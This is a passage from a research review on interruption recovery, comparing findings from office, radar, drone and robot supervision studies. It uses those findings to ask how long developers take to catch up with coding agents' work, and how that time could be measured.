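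People also seemed to prepare before leaving a task, as participants did in the experiment on simulated tank missions. When they put off responding to an e-mail alert, they finished 1.17 paragraphs per minute before switching, compared with 0.78 in ordinary work. But they didn't realise how long the switch would take. Even those who answered at once, intending to come straight back, were often away much longer than the reply needed.

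### Interrupted people who finished sooner

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) shows in a laboratory experiment that frequent interruptions don't bring simple tasks to a halt, as they would if each one took away 23 minutes of focus. The 48 participants, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager who had just returned from holiday to a full inbox. Each answered three batches of 12 e-mails, using a fact sheet about the company. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" in another room interrupted them every two minutes by phone or instant message. In one of these batches the questions concerned human resources, such as how many people were in the department that day. In the other they were about something else, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

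Excluding the time spent on interruptions, participants took 22.77 minutes to finish the uninterrupted batch, 20.31 minutes to finish the batch with related questions and 20.60 minutes to finish the one with unrelated questions. They made about the same number of errors in each batch and were equally polite. They wrote somewhat shorter e-mails when interrupted, though the difference was reliable only for related questions.

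Participants were interrupted about every two minutes, or about ten times per batch, yet they finished more than two minutes sooner than without interruptions. If each interruption had added 23 minutes, a batch would have taken nearly four hours longer. However, participants rated their stress above 9 on a 20-point scale with interruptions, compared with 6.9 without them, and they reported more frustration, time pressure and effort.

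Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect interruptions work faster and write less to make up for the time they will lose. They also acknowledge that each interruption may still have delayed people just afterwards, and that their faster work then hid the delay. They did not time the moments after each interruption, so the experiment doesn't show how long people took to resume. They measured about 20 minutes of work per batch, and nobody knows whether people could keep up this pace for a whole day.

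### What each study timed

The table lists the main figures. None of the people studied was supervising a software agent.

| Figure | What was timed | Who was studied |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute in 10% of programming sessions, over 30 minutes in about 30% | From returning to the code, after a gap of at least 15 minutes, to the first edit | 85 programmers, in 5,175 sessions with an edit (Parnin and Rugaber) |
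| 25 min 26 s | From leaving a piece of work to returning to it the same day | 24 employees of one company (Mark and colleagues) |
| 23 min 15 s | The same interval | 36 office workers (Mark) |
| 8 to 10 minutes | From leaving a task after an alert to opening any window left behind | 27 people at Microsoft (Iqbal and Horvitz) |
| 11 to 16 minutes | From opening that window to returning to the interrupted work | The same 27 people |
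| About 20.5 minutes with interruptions, 22.8 without | Answering 12 e-mails, leaving out the interruptions | 48 people, mostly students (Mark and colleagues) |

The 23 and 25 minutes measure the time before people returned to a task, so they can't be used as estimates of how long a supervisor takes to catch up with an agent. For an office worker, much of that time is a delay to the interrupted task. For a supervisor, it may cause no delay, since the agent can keep working. If the developer leaves the worksheet session for 25 minutes and the agent needs all 25, she loses only the time she then takes to catch up.

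Edit lag starts at the right moment, but it ends with a change to the code, which a supervisor may never make herself. Her first useful action may be to type one sentence about the PDF. The editor's recordings would also be misleading, because the agent's edits would fill the gaps from which Parnin and Rugaber inferred when a person had stopped working.

Iqbal and Horvitz's rule treats 15 seconds in a window as resumption, so it would count the developer as having resumed while she was still reading the word "done". The e-mail experiment avoids this problem because a finished reply is a clear result. But its participants had everything they needed in the message and the fact sheet, and phone calls changed neither.

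## What is different when the work has changed while the person was away?

When an air-defence operator looks away from a map of the airspace for two minutes, the aircraft have moved by the time the operator looks back. Like the supervisor of several software agents, people who monitor aircraft or supervise uncrewed vehicles have work that continues while they are away, and researchers have tested several ways of helping them catch up. The participants in these experiments supervised simulated aircraft and robots, not software agents.

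### Recalling the goal and finding the changes

St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, divide recovery into four stages. Before the interruption, a person may be able to prepare. On returning, they recall what they were doing, then find out what has changed, then work out what the changes mean and how to respond. Research on memory for goals covers preparing and recalling, but not finding changes.

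An operator can remember the goal, such as protecting their ship, and still miss that one of fifty aircraft has just turned towards it. Without help, they can only compare the map in front of them with the map they remember, and St. John and Smallman give two reasons why this works poorly. People remember little detail of a scene beyond what they needed at the time, so they have little to compare. They also have to work out which aircraft is which. If one aircraft has flown off and another with the same symbol is now near its old position, the operator may conclude that nothing has changed.

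Change blindness is the failure to notice visual changes. Even a short blank screen between two pictures of the same scene can hide a prominent difference, because the viewer no longer sees the change happen. People also overestimate how good they are at spotting changes. St. John and Smallman think that designers share this overconfidence, and that this is why most displays show only the current situation and leave the user to work out what is new.

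### A replay and a list

An obvious remedy is to replay the missed period at high speed. St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, tested this on 35 people recruited from their own company, local universities and an advertising website. Participants watched a map of about 50 aircraft around a warship and reported "significant" changes. A change was significant if an aircraft came within 75, 50 or 25 miles of the ship, newly appeared or suddenly lost height, unless it was friendly or keeping to a marked air lane.

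Each participant worked through three 15-minute scenarios, which averaged 36 significant changes each. Five times per scenario, the screen went blank without warning for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept flying. One or two changes occurred during a short interruption, and five or six during a long one.

The researchers gave five groups different displays. The first group had only the map and a panel of data on the selected aircraft. The second also had a button that replayed everything since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed, so a two-minute gap took six seconds to watch. The third had the same replay with red triangles marking the aircraft that had changed, and the fourth had the triangles on the live map but no replay. The fifth had a table called CHEX, short for Change History Explicit, whose rows each gave the time, the aircraft and a short description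 of one change. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map.

The table shows the average time participants took to report a change correctly. The researchers did not count time during interruptions, so if a change happened during one, they measured from the participant's return.

| Display | Changes during live monitoring | Changes during an interruption | Interrupted changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
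| Map only | 17 s | 23 s | 48% |
| Map and replay | 22 s | 32 s | About half |
| Map and list of changes | 1 s | 10 s | None |

One second looks too short to notice a new row and make the clicks needed to report it, but the list was clearly the fastest of the five displays. People using it took longer after an interruption, probably because they had several changes to report at once. These times therefore include the wait while a person deals with earlier items, so they don't measure resumption lag as the time to a first useful action. A supervisor returning to a long list of an agent's changes would face the same wait.

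People with the plain replay were slower than people with only a map and missed about as many changes, though St. John and colleagues describe the replay as worse than no help at all. The replay didn't mark what had changed, so participants still had to spot each change by eye, and they weren't following the live map while they watched. Yet they used it more than 30 times per scenario, although there were only five interruptions, and as much in the last scenario as in the first. St. John and colleagues infer that people trust a replay because it looks like the events themselves.

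People who had triangles on the live map missed few changes but made more errors than any other group. A triangle showed which aircraft had changed but not how, so they often guessed.

The experiment was especially favourable to the list because the participants only had to report significant changes, which the software had already found and written down. Smallman had also designed the table. Each group had only about seven people, but the difference was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The experiment didn't test whether a list helps someone who also has decisions to make.

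### Several jobs at once

Later experiments at Université Laval in Quebec addressed that question. *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015) reports on 62 students who worked with a simulated radar screen showing at most ten aircraft. The students checked five properties of each aircraft, such as its country of origin and whether it carried weapons, and classified it as hostile, uncertain or non-hostile. They also judged how soon each hostile aircraft would reach the ship, and fired a missile at the aircraft. Twenty students had a table of changes modelled on CHEX, 21 had a timeline showing when each aircraft would arrive, and 21 had neither.

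Each student played 16 four-minute scenarios. In half of them, the screen switched for 24 seconds to three yes-or-no questions about the mission while the aircraft kept moving. Students with no aid made their first click 2.15 seconds after returning, compared with 2.57 seconds for those with the table and 2.95 for those with the timeline. In the 20 seconds after the interruption, students took longer over each decision than just before it. In the next 20 seconds, those without an aid returned to their earlier speed, while the other two groups still seemed slightly slower.

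The students with an aid also defended the ship less well, destroying hostile aircraft later than the students without one. The difference was reliable for the timeline group but uncertain for the table group. It was about as large in scenarios without an interruption, so the aids seem to have hindered the work in general. The table group reported more mental effort and time pressure, although they spent only about 5% of the 40 seconds after an interruption looking at the table.

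The table may have done badly partly because it listed every change, important or not, and partly because of how Hodgetts and colleagues designed the experiment. To keep the scenarios comparable, they made sure that no aircraft became hostile during the interruption or in the 20 seconds before or after it, so the students missed nothing urgent. The result shows the drawbacks of a change list when little of importance has changed, but it can't show how much the list would help when something has gone wrong.

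Hodgetts and colleagues used eye tracking to compare the area of the screen a student last looked at before the interruption with the first one they looked at afterwards. The two matched 49% of the time without an aid, 64% with the table and 79% with the timeline, yet the students without an aid were the quickest to resume. In tasks that don't change during an interruption, people tend to look back to where they were, which helps them recall what they were doing. Here, the students without an aid looked around more widely, and Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that they were building a new picture of the situation, as Salvucci's theory of reconstruction predicts. That interpretation is plausible, but the groups also had different screens, which could explain both the eye movements and the speed.

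*Supporting dynamic change detection* reports two more experiments on a version of the same simulation. In the first, 51 students classified aircraft, judged how soon they would arrive, fired missiles and watched for aircraft that turned from harmless to threatening. Students with the CHEX table were worse at noticing these changes than those without it, and they reported a heavier workload. In the second experiment, detecting changes was the only task, and the table helped.

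People can miss a change because they never look at it, or because they have too much else on their minds to register it when they do. A list of changes helps with the first problem, but makes the second more likely because it is one more thing to watch. When the developer returns to the worksheet session, her situation is closer to the St. John experiment, because her first job is to find out what has changed. If she reads the list while two other agents are waiting for answers, her situation is closer to that of the students in Quebec.

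### Four uncrewed aircraft

The current map can also give an operator too little information to act on, even if they read all of it correctly. *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Scott, Mercier and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment that included this problem, in which people supervised four uncrewed aerial vehicles, or drones. In one situation, a danger zone appeared on a drone's route during an interruption and drifted south. Someone who saw only the current map could send the drone around either side, but someone who knew the zone was moving south would send it around the north.

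Scott and colleagues thought the earlier replay had failed because it neither highlighted events nor let people choose what to watch, although one of its two versions had marked changes in red. Their own display had a timeline with a bookmark icon for each event. In one version, selecting a bookmark showed the map as it had been at that moment. Another version could also play a chosen period at about ten times normal speed.

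Nine students took part. Some used one of the two versions, and the others used neither. During a 35-minute mission, each student went to another room six times and spent about two minutes finding places on an online map. Three of the decisions they faced on their return had only one possible answer. The other three had several, and the best one depended on what had happened while they were away.

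Students with a timeline or replay detected 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for those without, but they didn't recover reliably faster. Scott and colleagues also report that these students made significantly better decisions in the simple cases. However, the p value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance alone, was 0.102, above the researchers' threshold for significance of 0.10. In the complex cases, where a record of past events should matter most, decisions were about equally good with and without a timeline or replay.

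With nine people, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect. The comparison group also had some help, because everyone's screen included a message history with critical messages in red. The students with a timeline usually read both the timeline and the messages before acting, which may be why they tended to be slower when the change was simple. Several found the timeline cluttered. They relied on the bookmarks for threats and targets when making decisions, and used those for the drones' own status only to fill in a report afterwards.

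Scott and colleagues recommend showing only events relevant to the operator's goals. A later aid may have worked better. The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* reports that people in a simulated drone mission with a commander and a team of operators recovered faster and more accurately with interruption assistance.

### Moving from one robot to the next

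An operator supervising several robots is away from most of them at any moment, even without interruptions. Switching between robots can be slow when the operator has to study video from each, and the delay varies by task. In a simulated game of capture the flag, people supervising four or eight partly autonomous robots were slower when they changed to a different kind of action than when they repeated the same one. The change slowed them more when the robots were more automated, but no more with eight robots than with four.

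Olsen and Goodrich expected that the time it takes to understand a robot's situation would rise with the number of robots. The game doesn't settle this, because it measured the effect of changing from one kind of action to another, which an operator can do without moving to an unfamiliar robot. The effect of automation is more relevant to agents, because a highly automated robot has probably done more that its operator didn't decide. A coding agent that works alone for an hour is an extreme case.

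Advice about which robot to attend to doesn't necessarily help. In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which operators received guidance based on a demonstrably better way of choosing the next robot, yet performed no better. The researchers had earlier suggested that this might be because operators lost the choice of when and where to switch. Operators may also have had no chance to think about a robot before the software sent them to it, but this is only a guess.

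### Where software agents differ

A radar display shows where things are and what state they are in, whereas an agent's work consists of code, text and decisions. Software can compare two versions of a text exactly. If the developer's project is under version control, which keeps earlier versions of every file, she can see each line that the agent has added or removed. She doesn't have to remember the old code or work out which piece became which, so the step that people handled so badly in the radar experiments is mostly automatic for code.

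But a complete list of changed lines doesn't show which changes are significant. In the naval experiments, a few rules could define significant changes in advance, such as an unknown aircraft crossing the 25-mile ring. Nobody can write equally general rules for code, where one altered setting may matter more than 300 new lines of tests. The assumption behind the bug that Danjou's team missed didn't appear in the changed lines.

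The missing PDF fix is even harder to find this way, because a list of changes doesn't include changes that were never made. The radar participants had one goal throughout, so they hardly needed to recall it, but the developer has to check each session against a different request.

St. John and Smallman suggest trip wires, simple automatic checks that alert the user when something crosses a threshold. For the worksheet generator, this could be a test that exports a sheet to PDF and fails if the line breaks are missing. Unlike a change list, the test would catch work that the agent had left undone. Someone has to think of it in advance, though, and the best time is when the developer writes her request and still has both requirements in mind.

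Some changes in an agent's session arrive as messages. The closest radar-era evidence on these is a mission supervision experiment described by St. John and Smallman. A row of icons replaced the table of changes, with each icon showing a message's sender, time and topic. After an interruption, people found summary information and particular topics more easily by scanning the icons than by searching through chat messages. Showing new messages in full immediately and keeping older ones hidden also worked better than making people open each message.

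The pace is also very different. In the St. John experiment, a significant change came about every 25 seconds, and nobody was away for more than two minutes. The developer was away for an hour. A replay of that hour at 20 times normal speed would last three minutes, and she would have to read code and test output at that speed. Her nearest equivalent to a replay is scrolling through the whole conversation from the top. The radar results give reason to doubt that this is the best way to catch up, even if it feels thorough.

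The files of an agent that has finished stay as they are while the developer reviews them, unlike an aircraft that keeps closing in while the operator is still looking for it. She can spend ten minutes reading the worksheet changes without harming that session, so the half-second differences between the Quebec groups would mean little to her. She has more reason to hurry with an agent that is still working, which may be building on a mistake, and with one that is waiting for an answer, because its idle time also reduces the number of agents she can usefully supervise.

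The developer can also ask an agent what it did, which a radar operator can't do with an unknown aircraft. But the agent is reporting on its own work, whereas separate software produced the table in the naval experiment by tracking the aircraft. The participants who used that table missed nothing. She can check the agent's answer against the changed files, or run the export herself and look at the PDF.

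## How long does it take to catch up with a software agent, and how can that be measured?

No published study seems to have timed people as they catch up with a software agent's work. Interviews, surveys and personal accounts describe what is hard about returning to an agent, but not how long it takes. Usage logs show when people sent their next message, but not when they came back to the session. That leaves estimates based on reading speed. Reading everything an agent writes in an average stretch of work would take about ten minutes, but most returns are probably much shorter because people skim and most stretches of work are small.

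### What developers report

Long and colleagues interviewed their 14 participants in June 2026. Half were PhD students working as research interns, and ten had run several sessions at once more than 30 times. On average, participants estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several sessions at once and 49% with a single session. The most sessions each participant had run at once ranged from three to eight, although one also described handing small, separate jobs to 20 cloud sessions.

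None of the participants said how long catching up took. They did describe losing track of which session was working on which feature, and even briefly turning away from one window often meant missing a change in another. To tell when an agent needed them, they watched for whether it had finished, asked a question, hit an error, or was taking longer than it should. They most often missed questions and errors, which needed the quickest response. A study that timed catching up from the moment the agent stopped would therefore also count the time the supervisor took to notice.

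Long and colleagues surveyed 16 other developers before their experiment, and 14 said that switching between sessions was mentally taxing. 11 had missed changes in an agent's status, 11 struggled to recall what they had already accomplished, and 10 were unsure when to step in. These answers can't be converted into minutes, because a developer who loses thirty seconds at each switch might find it as taxing as one who loses ten minutes.

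The experiment measured how quickly participants completed tasks, not how quickly they resumed them. Long and colleagues recorded the participants' screens, so someone could still measure resumption times from the recordings. However, each block of work lasted only 20 minutes, which Long and colleagues acknowledge may understate how hard it is to recover context.

People who write about their own work with agents come closer to saying how long catching up takes. Danjou describes his day with seven terminals as "dozens of context switches, each lasting minutes". He seems to include the time he spends reviewing, approving and redirecting, as well as catching up. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, lists what he has to recall when he moves between agents: where the task started, which approach the agent settled on, and which of his earlier decisions still limit what he can accept.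 If he realises he has lost track of how far to trust an agent, he rereads everything it produced. He now picks tasks whose results he can review in 30 minutes. This is a planning target that covers judging the work as well as remembering what it was for.

Simon Willison, a programmer who runs agents in parallel, posted in February 2026 that he had lost a whole feature. He knew he had it the day before but couldn't find which copy of the project it was in. He had been working in a temporary folder and lost the code when his computer crashed, but the agent's session logs still contained it. He had trouble finding the work rather than understanding it, and a study that timed his return from the moment he started looking would combine the time spent on each.

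### What usage logs record

Coding agents log each session and record the time of every event. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected these logs from their own daily work with Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents. The collection covers 4,265 sessions by 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026.

One study measured the time between each developer message and the event before it in the session. The median gap was 1.4 minutes. One gap in ten was longer than 20.6 minutes, and one in a hundred was longer than 13.9 hours, which suggests that the developer had gone home for the night. These long gaps pull the average up to 46.7 minutes, so hardly any gaps are close to that length.

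Zhu and colleagues label these gaps "human thinking", but they include sleep, meetings and work on other sessions as well as reading and typing. If a developer came back after the agent had stopped, catching up took no longer than the gap. If the developer had been reading along while the agent worked, the gap leaves out some of that reading. Many of the shortest gaps probably come from people who never left, so a median of 1.4 minutes doesn't show that returning is quick.

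The logs also misclassify some waiting. When an agent asks its supervisor a question through a tool made for that purpose, Zhu and colleagues count the time until the answer as time spent running a tool. If the agent on the server bug had asked its question this way, its wait for the developer, which lasted most of an hour, would not have appeared as a gap before her next message.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) covers a much larger set of logs, from 35,037 sessions with one coding agent over 24 hours. In the median session, the agent was working for only 20% of the time the session was open. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight. Again, the pauses don't measure how long people took to catch up, because the agent could also have been waiting for a test to finish or for a helper agent it had started, and logs from a single day can't show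 a return two days later.

The logs are more informative about how long agents work after each message. In Zhu and colleagues' collection, half of all requests took the agent 38 seconds or less, and nine in ten took less than 6.4 minutes. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, found that the length exceeded by only one in a thousand stretches of work rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions from open-source developers, the same measure was 55 minutes from January to September 2026.

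An agent given one request therefore almost always stops within an hour. If the worksheet agent was typical, it was idle for most of the developer's meeting, and she would have found the same files after ten minutes as after sixty.

### An estimate from reading speed

Long and colleagues write that an agent produces about 3,200 words for a single user task. They give 238 words a minute as the average speed at which adults silently read English non-fiction, a figure from a 2019 review by Marc Brysbaert. At that speed, 3,200 words take a little over 13 minutes to read.

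The figure of 3,200 words is per prompt, not per task. It includes everything the agent writes between one message from the user and the next, and it applies only to sessions in which a language model, reading the transcript, rated the user as an expert at the task. It comes from *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In sessions with novices, the agent wrote roughly 600 words per prompt, and the average across all sessions was 2,400.

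The table converts these figures into reading times and adds a short case and a long case. In the short case, the supervisor reads what an agent wrote in one step (one call to the language model). The median in Zhu and colleagues' logs is 214 tokens (word fragments), or about 160 words. In the long case, the supervisor rereads a whole session of four prompts, the typical number in Anthropic's data.

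| What the supervisor reads | Words | Time at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| One step of the agent's work | About 160 | 40 seconds |
| Everything since the last prompt, novice user | About 600 | 2.5 minutes |
| Everything since the last prompt, average | 2,400 | 10 minutes |
| Everything since the last prompt, expert user | 3,200 | 13 minutes |
| A whole session of four prompts | 9,600 | 40 minutes |

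Nobody measured these times. The novice, average and expert rows assume that the supervisor had read everything up to her last message. The last row assumes that she had lost track and started again, as Osmani describes. If the agent ends with a message about as long as a single step, she would need roughly the time in the first row to read only that message. In the worksheet session, reading only that message would take her about 40 seconds and leave her believing that the PDF worked.

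Word counts can lead to estimates of catch-up time that are too low or too high. Much of what a coding agent writes is probably code, which people read more slowly than prose. Long and colleagues cite a blog post that estimates a focused reader's speed at 20 to 40 lines a minute, and at that rate 300 new lines of tests would take 7.5 to 15 minutes. But they also cite research in which developers skimmed or ignored long records of an agent's work. The totals also leave out time spent on anything except reading the agent's words, such as finding the original request, running the export, deciding what to do and typing the next instruction.

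The averages are also higher than is typical, because a few very long runs produce much of the text. Zhu and colleagues' totals give an average of about 3,600 words per request, but in half of the requests the agent used no more than two tools. The word count also includes reasoning that is encrypted in the logs, which nobody can read. The median gap before the next message was 1.4 minutes, enough time to read about 330 words. Ten minutes is therefore a plausible time for reading a substantial piece of agent work in full, but too long for most returns to an agent.

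### Timing a return

A study can replace such estimates only if it records when the supervisor comes back. The logs of Claude Code and Codex contain every message she sends, everything the agent writes for her to see, and each tool it uses, but they don't record which window she is looking at. The table uses invented times to show how this affects the worksheet session.

| Time | What happens | In the agent's log? |
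|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The developer sends her request and leaves | Yes, the request |
| 10:10 | The agent reports that it is done | Yes |
| 11:00 | She opens the session | No |
| 11:02 | She opens the list of changed files | No |
| 11:06 | She starts typing | No |
| 11:07 | She tells the agent to fix the PDF export | Yes |

The agent's log shows a gap of 57 minutes between "done" and the supervisor's next message. She was away for 60 minutes, and the agent sat idle for the last 50 of them. Her resumption lag was seven minutes, six spent finding out what to say and one typing it. Software that records which window is active, like the program Iqbal and Horvitz installed on office computers, would supply the three times missing from the log. It should run across the whole computer, because people read changed files in an editor and look at PDFs in another program.

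A study should also stop the clock at the next substantive instruction, meaning one that tells the agent something about the work that it couldn't have taken from the previous request. "Thanks" and "continue" don't qualify. Neither does "what did you change?", because the supervisor is still catching up when she asks it. Approving a command is harder to classify, because she may do it at a glance or only after working out what the command would delete. It would be safest to record approvals separately. Two people should label the messages without knowing how long each return took, so that they don't mistake a slow reply for a more thoughtful one.

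A supervisor sometimes returns to a session without giving any instruction. If the work is right, she should accept it, for example by merging the changes into the main version of the project. At least half of the sessions in Zhu and colleagues' logs contain only one request, so a study that timed only instructions would have nothing to measure in them. On other visits she only looks at the session and leaves, much like the programming sessions in which Parnin and Rugaber found no edit. The study should include these visits and report how many there were, since they also take up her time and may make the next return easier.

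She might also open the worksheet session, notice the question in the server session, answer it and come back. If the clock keeps running while she is away, the server work is counted as catching up on the worksheet, but pausing it leaves out the effort of starting again. A study can report both the total time and the time spent in the task's own windows.

The record should also show when the agent replaces the conversation so far with a summary, which it does when a long session nears the limit of how much text the language model can take in. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* found 3,170 of these replacements in its 35,037 sessions. They took 156 seconds on average, and almost all cut the text by more than 70%. A supervisor who comes back during one may have to wait. If she comes back afterwards and asks why the agent changed something, it may have to answer from a summary that leaves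 out the reason.

Labelling messages requires reading them, which makes it hard to reuse published data. Zhu and colleagues removed the text from their public logs to protect the developers' privacy and kept only the length of each message. Anthropic's researchers had a language model classify sessions instead of reading them themselves, and the same method could find substantive instructions in large numbers of logs. They caution that these classifications are hard to check, because coding sessions can be too long and complicated for people to label reliably.

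### Checking that the return was correct

If only time were measured, the developer could seem to catch up quickly by typing a thank-you and closing the window. Hapuarachchi and Edwards are planning a study that would count a return as correct only if the person can state the original goal, explain what has changed and give a suitable next instruction. If the developer remembered only the preview, she would fail because she could not state the original goal.

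Participants, including people who don't program professionally, will learn several small projects and leave them. When they return after a short break, and again the next day, they will find that an agent has asked a question, made an incomplete fix or changed something unexpected. The researchers set up each situation, so they know what a correct answer is, which nobody can know for certain from logs of ordinary work.

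Each participant will use three ways to return to the agents: a list of clearly named sessions, a flat layout in which every project keeps its position, and a room with desks. All three lead to the same terminals, task descriptions, changed files and editor, so any difference should come from how people find and recognise their work. Hapuarachchi and Edwards hope that a familiar place will remind people what they meant to do there, because people tend to recall things better where they learned them, but they also cite an experiment in which returning to the original room did not restore people's memory.

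They plan to record unsafe instructions separately but don't define them. A precaution in their own tool suggests what they mean. It pastes a drafted instruction into the terminal but leaves the person to send it, because the terminal might be showing a login or a request for approval. A supervisor who types "yes, go ahead" to answer what she remembers as a design question could be approving a command to delete files.

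Asking people to state the goal may itself help them remember it. Researchers could instead let participants send their instruction first, then cover the screen and ask about the goal and the changes. The questions then could not influence the instruction, though writing it might still improve the answers.

Averaging times over correct returns only can also make a worse tool look faster. Suppose people using one tool get five easy returns right in a minute each and five hard ones wrong, while people using another get all ten right, taking one minute for each easy return and five for each hard one. The average time for a correct return is one minute with the first tool and three with the second. Researchers can avoid this distortion by timing each return until the person gives a correct instruction, or by always reporting the share of correct returns next to the times.

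A supervisor can do a weaker version of the test in everyday work. Before scrolling up, she writes one line saying what she asked for, and later compares it with the request in the log. It is harder to tell whether her instruction was suitable. If she has to withdraw it a few messages later, the log will show that, but a wrong instruction will look the same as a right one if she never notices the mistake.

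### Time away, other sessions and the amount of change

A longer absence gives the supervisor more time to forget and to visit other sessions, and often leaves more changes to read. Researchers could not separate these causes of slower catch-up just by plotting catch-up time against time away.

Agents usually stop before the supervisor returns, so the amount of change is the easiest factor to separate from the others. If an agent finishes after four minutes, the supervisor finds the same work whether she comes back after ten minutes or an hour. Any difference in catch-up time must then come from the longer absence or from what she did during it. Forgetting the next step probably adds only a second or two, as with the simulated video recorder, but forgetting why she rejected an earlier approach might add much more.

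Researchers could isolate the effect of the number of sessions visited in a similar way. One group would spend 20 minutes away on a single other session, and another would spend five minutes on each of four. If newer goals interfere with older ones, as Altmann and Trafton's theory holds, the second group should take longer to recall the original goal. Researchers would also need to count distinct requests, since several windows can share one. In November 2025, Willison had six terminals open but only one request to remember, because each was running the same set of instructions on a different project. Danjou's seven terminals, by contrast, held several different jobs.

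An agent's running time is a poor guide to how much it changed. Long and colleagues put ordinary reading speed at about 5.3 tokens a second, and the agents in Zhu and colleagues' logs typically wrote 34 to 47, or six to nine times as fast. But those agents spent about 60% of their working time running tools. An agent might work for ten minutes and change only two lines because it spent nearly all of that time on tests. A study should therefore count the words the agent wrote and the lines and files it changed, and record these separately from running time.

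Even those counts miss some of what makes a return slow, including any work the agent left undone. A developer may need less time to catch up on two hundred changed lines in code she wrote herself than on twenty in code she has never opened. Researchers could ask her to rate how well she knows the changed files, preferably before she reads the changes, so that a difficult return doesn't lower her rating.

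Catch-up times are also hard to compare between people. In Anthropic's data, the agent wrote about five times as much per prompt for experts as for novices. The gap was smaller, but still there, after the researchers adjusted for the kind of work each group chose. Experts may therefore return to more text than novices and still understand it sooner. It is safer to compare each person's catch-up times only with their own.

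### Easy sessions first

The order in which a supervisor opens sessions can create a link between waiting time and catch-up time that has nothing to do with memory. For example, three agents might finish at the same moment. Two have made small fixes that take two minutes each to catch up on, and the third has made a large change that takes ten minutes, however long it has been waiting. If the supervisor opens the small ones first, the large one waits longest and also takes longest to catch up on, so a researcher reading the log would conclude that waiting slows catching up. If the supervisor opens the large one first, the researcher would conclude that waiting speeds it up.

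People might return first to either their most demanding session or their easiest. Some of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed chose one main task to follow closely and left the others for later, so they might return soonest to their most demanding session. Others may clear small jobs first because those are quick to finish. People might also put off a session they expect to be unpleasant. Long absences would then coincide with difficult work even if every agent had changed the same amount.

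The most reliable remedy is to randomise the order in which the supervisor opens sessions. In an experiment, researchers can tell participants which session to open next. During normal work, a tool could occasionally suggest a session at random, and researchers could compare only those returns, provided that people usually follow the suggestion and the study records when they don't. Where neither is possible, the supervisor can rate how hard she expects each session to be before opening any of them. These ratings won't remove the bias, but they show how strongly she favours easy work.

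People never return to some sessions. Anthropic classed a session as abandoned if it ran into trouble, failed and produced no code. This happened in 19% of novices' troubled sessions and 5 to 7% of more experienced users' troubled sessions. Some of these people may have given up because catching up was too hard, and a study that averages catch-up times only for completed returns would leave them out. A study can include them by reporting the share of sessions people returned to within an hour, a day and a week, and listing the rest as unfinished.

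## How does catching up add to the time each agent needs from its supervisor?

While the developer works out what is wrong with the worksheet, she can't answer the question in the server session. Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, describes the supervisor as "exactly one serial processor" through which all the judging and steering has to pass. Robot researchers have a formula that uses this limit to estimate how many robots one person can supervise, but no published study seems to have tested it on people supervising software agents.

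### How many visits fit into one neglect time

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derive the formula from a simple picture. An operator finishes with one robot, which can now work alone for a while. Before it needs attention again, the operator can visit other robots, one after another. If three visits fit into that time, the operator can manage those three robots as well as the first, which makes four. In general,

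fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

where the 1 stands for the first robot. Olsen and Goodrich had already reached the same result by asking what share of an operator's time one robot takes up. A robot that needs a quarter of the operator's time leaves room for four.

Olsen and Wood count only active robots, so the "+1" applies only if a robot keeps working while its supervisor attends to it. It applies to a car, which keeps moving while its driver steers, but not to a factory robot, which stands still while someone sets it up. An agent that has stopped to report is like the factory robot. If the formula, with its "+1", gives seven, the supervisor can keep seven sessions in rotation, but only six agents are working while she deals with the seventh.

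The formula gives an upper limit and assumes that the robots are alike. For a mixed group, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can be left alone long enough for the supervisor to visit all the others. Suppose the worksheet agent can run alone for 12 minutes and needs 3 minutes per visit, the server agent can run for 5 minutes and needs 6, and the agent writing tests can run for 20 minutes and needs 2. The server agent can run just long enough for the supervisor to make the other two visits, which take 5 minutes in total. If a fourth agent needed even one minute per visit, the visits to the others would take longer than the server agent can run alone, although the worksheet and test agents would still have time to spare.

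The formula also assumes that the robots are independent, meaning that none can do another's job or affect how well another performs. One of Crandall and colleagues' own experiments did not meet this assumption. They measured 13 people working with one kind of robot at a time and used the results to predict how quickly 24 others would find targets with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex mazes, people with less autonomous robots finished much sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any target, so these people stationed the robots in different areas and ignored those with nothing nearby.

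When software agents depend on each other, a late visit to one can also create work in another. For example, if the supervisor returns late to the worksheet session, the agent writing tests may already have treated the broken PDF export as correct.

### The parts of a visit

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot to attend to, switching context by recovering that robot's goal and problems, solving the problem, and giving the command. Catching up is the second part, when the developer recalls that she asked for two fixes and finds only one. Olsen and Wood say that ordinary desktop software generally involves only the last two parts. With several robots, giving the command took a minor part of the time.

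Software that picks the next robot automatically saves the operator the time and effort of choosing. But Olsen and Goodrich warn that catching up may then take longer, because the operator doesn't know why the software picked that robot.

Most of the catching up happens in the operator's head, so Olsen and Wood could not time it directly. They measured how long robots stayed active after a command and divided that by the average number of active robots. They call the result interaction effort and use it only for comparisons.

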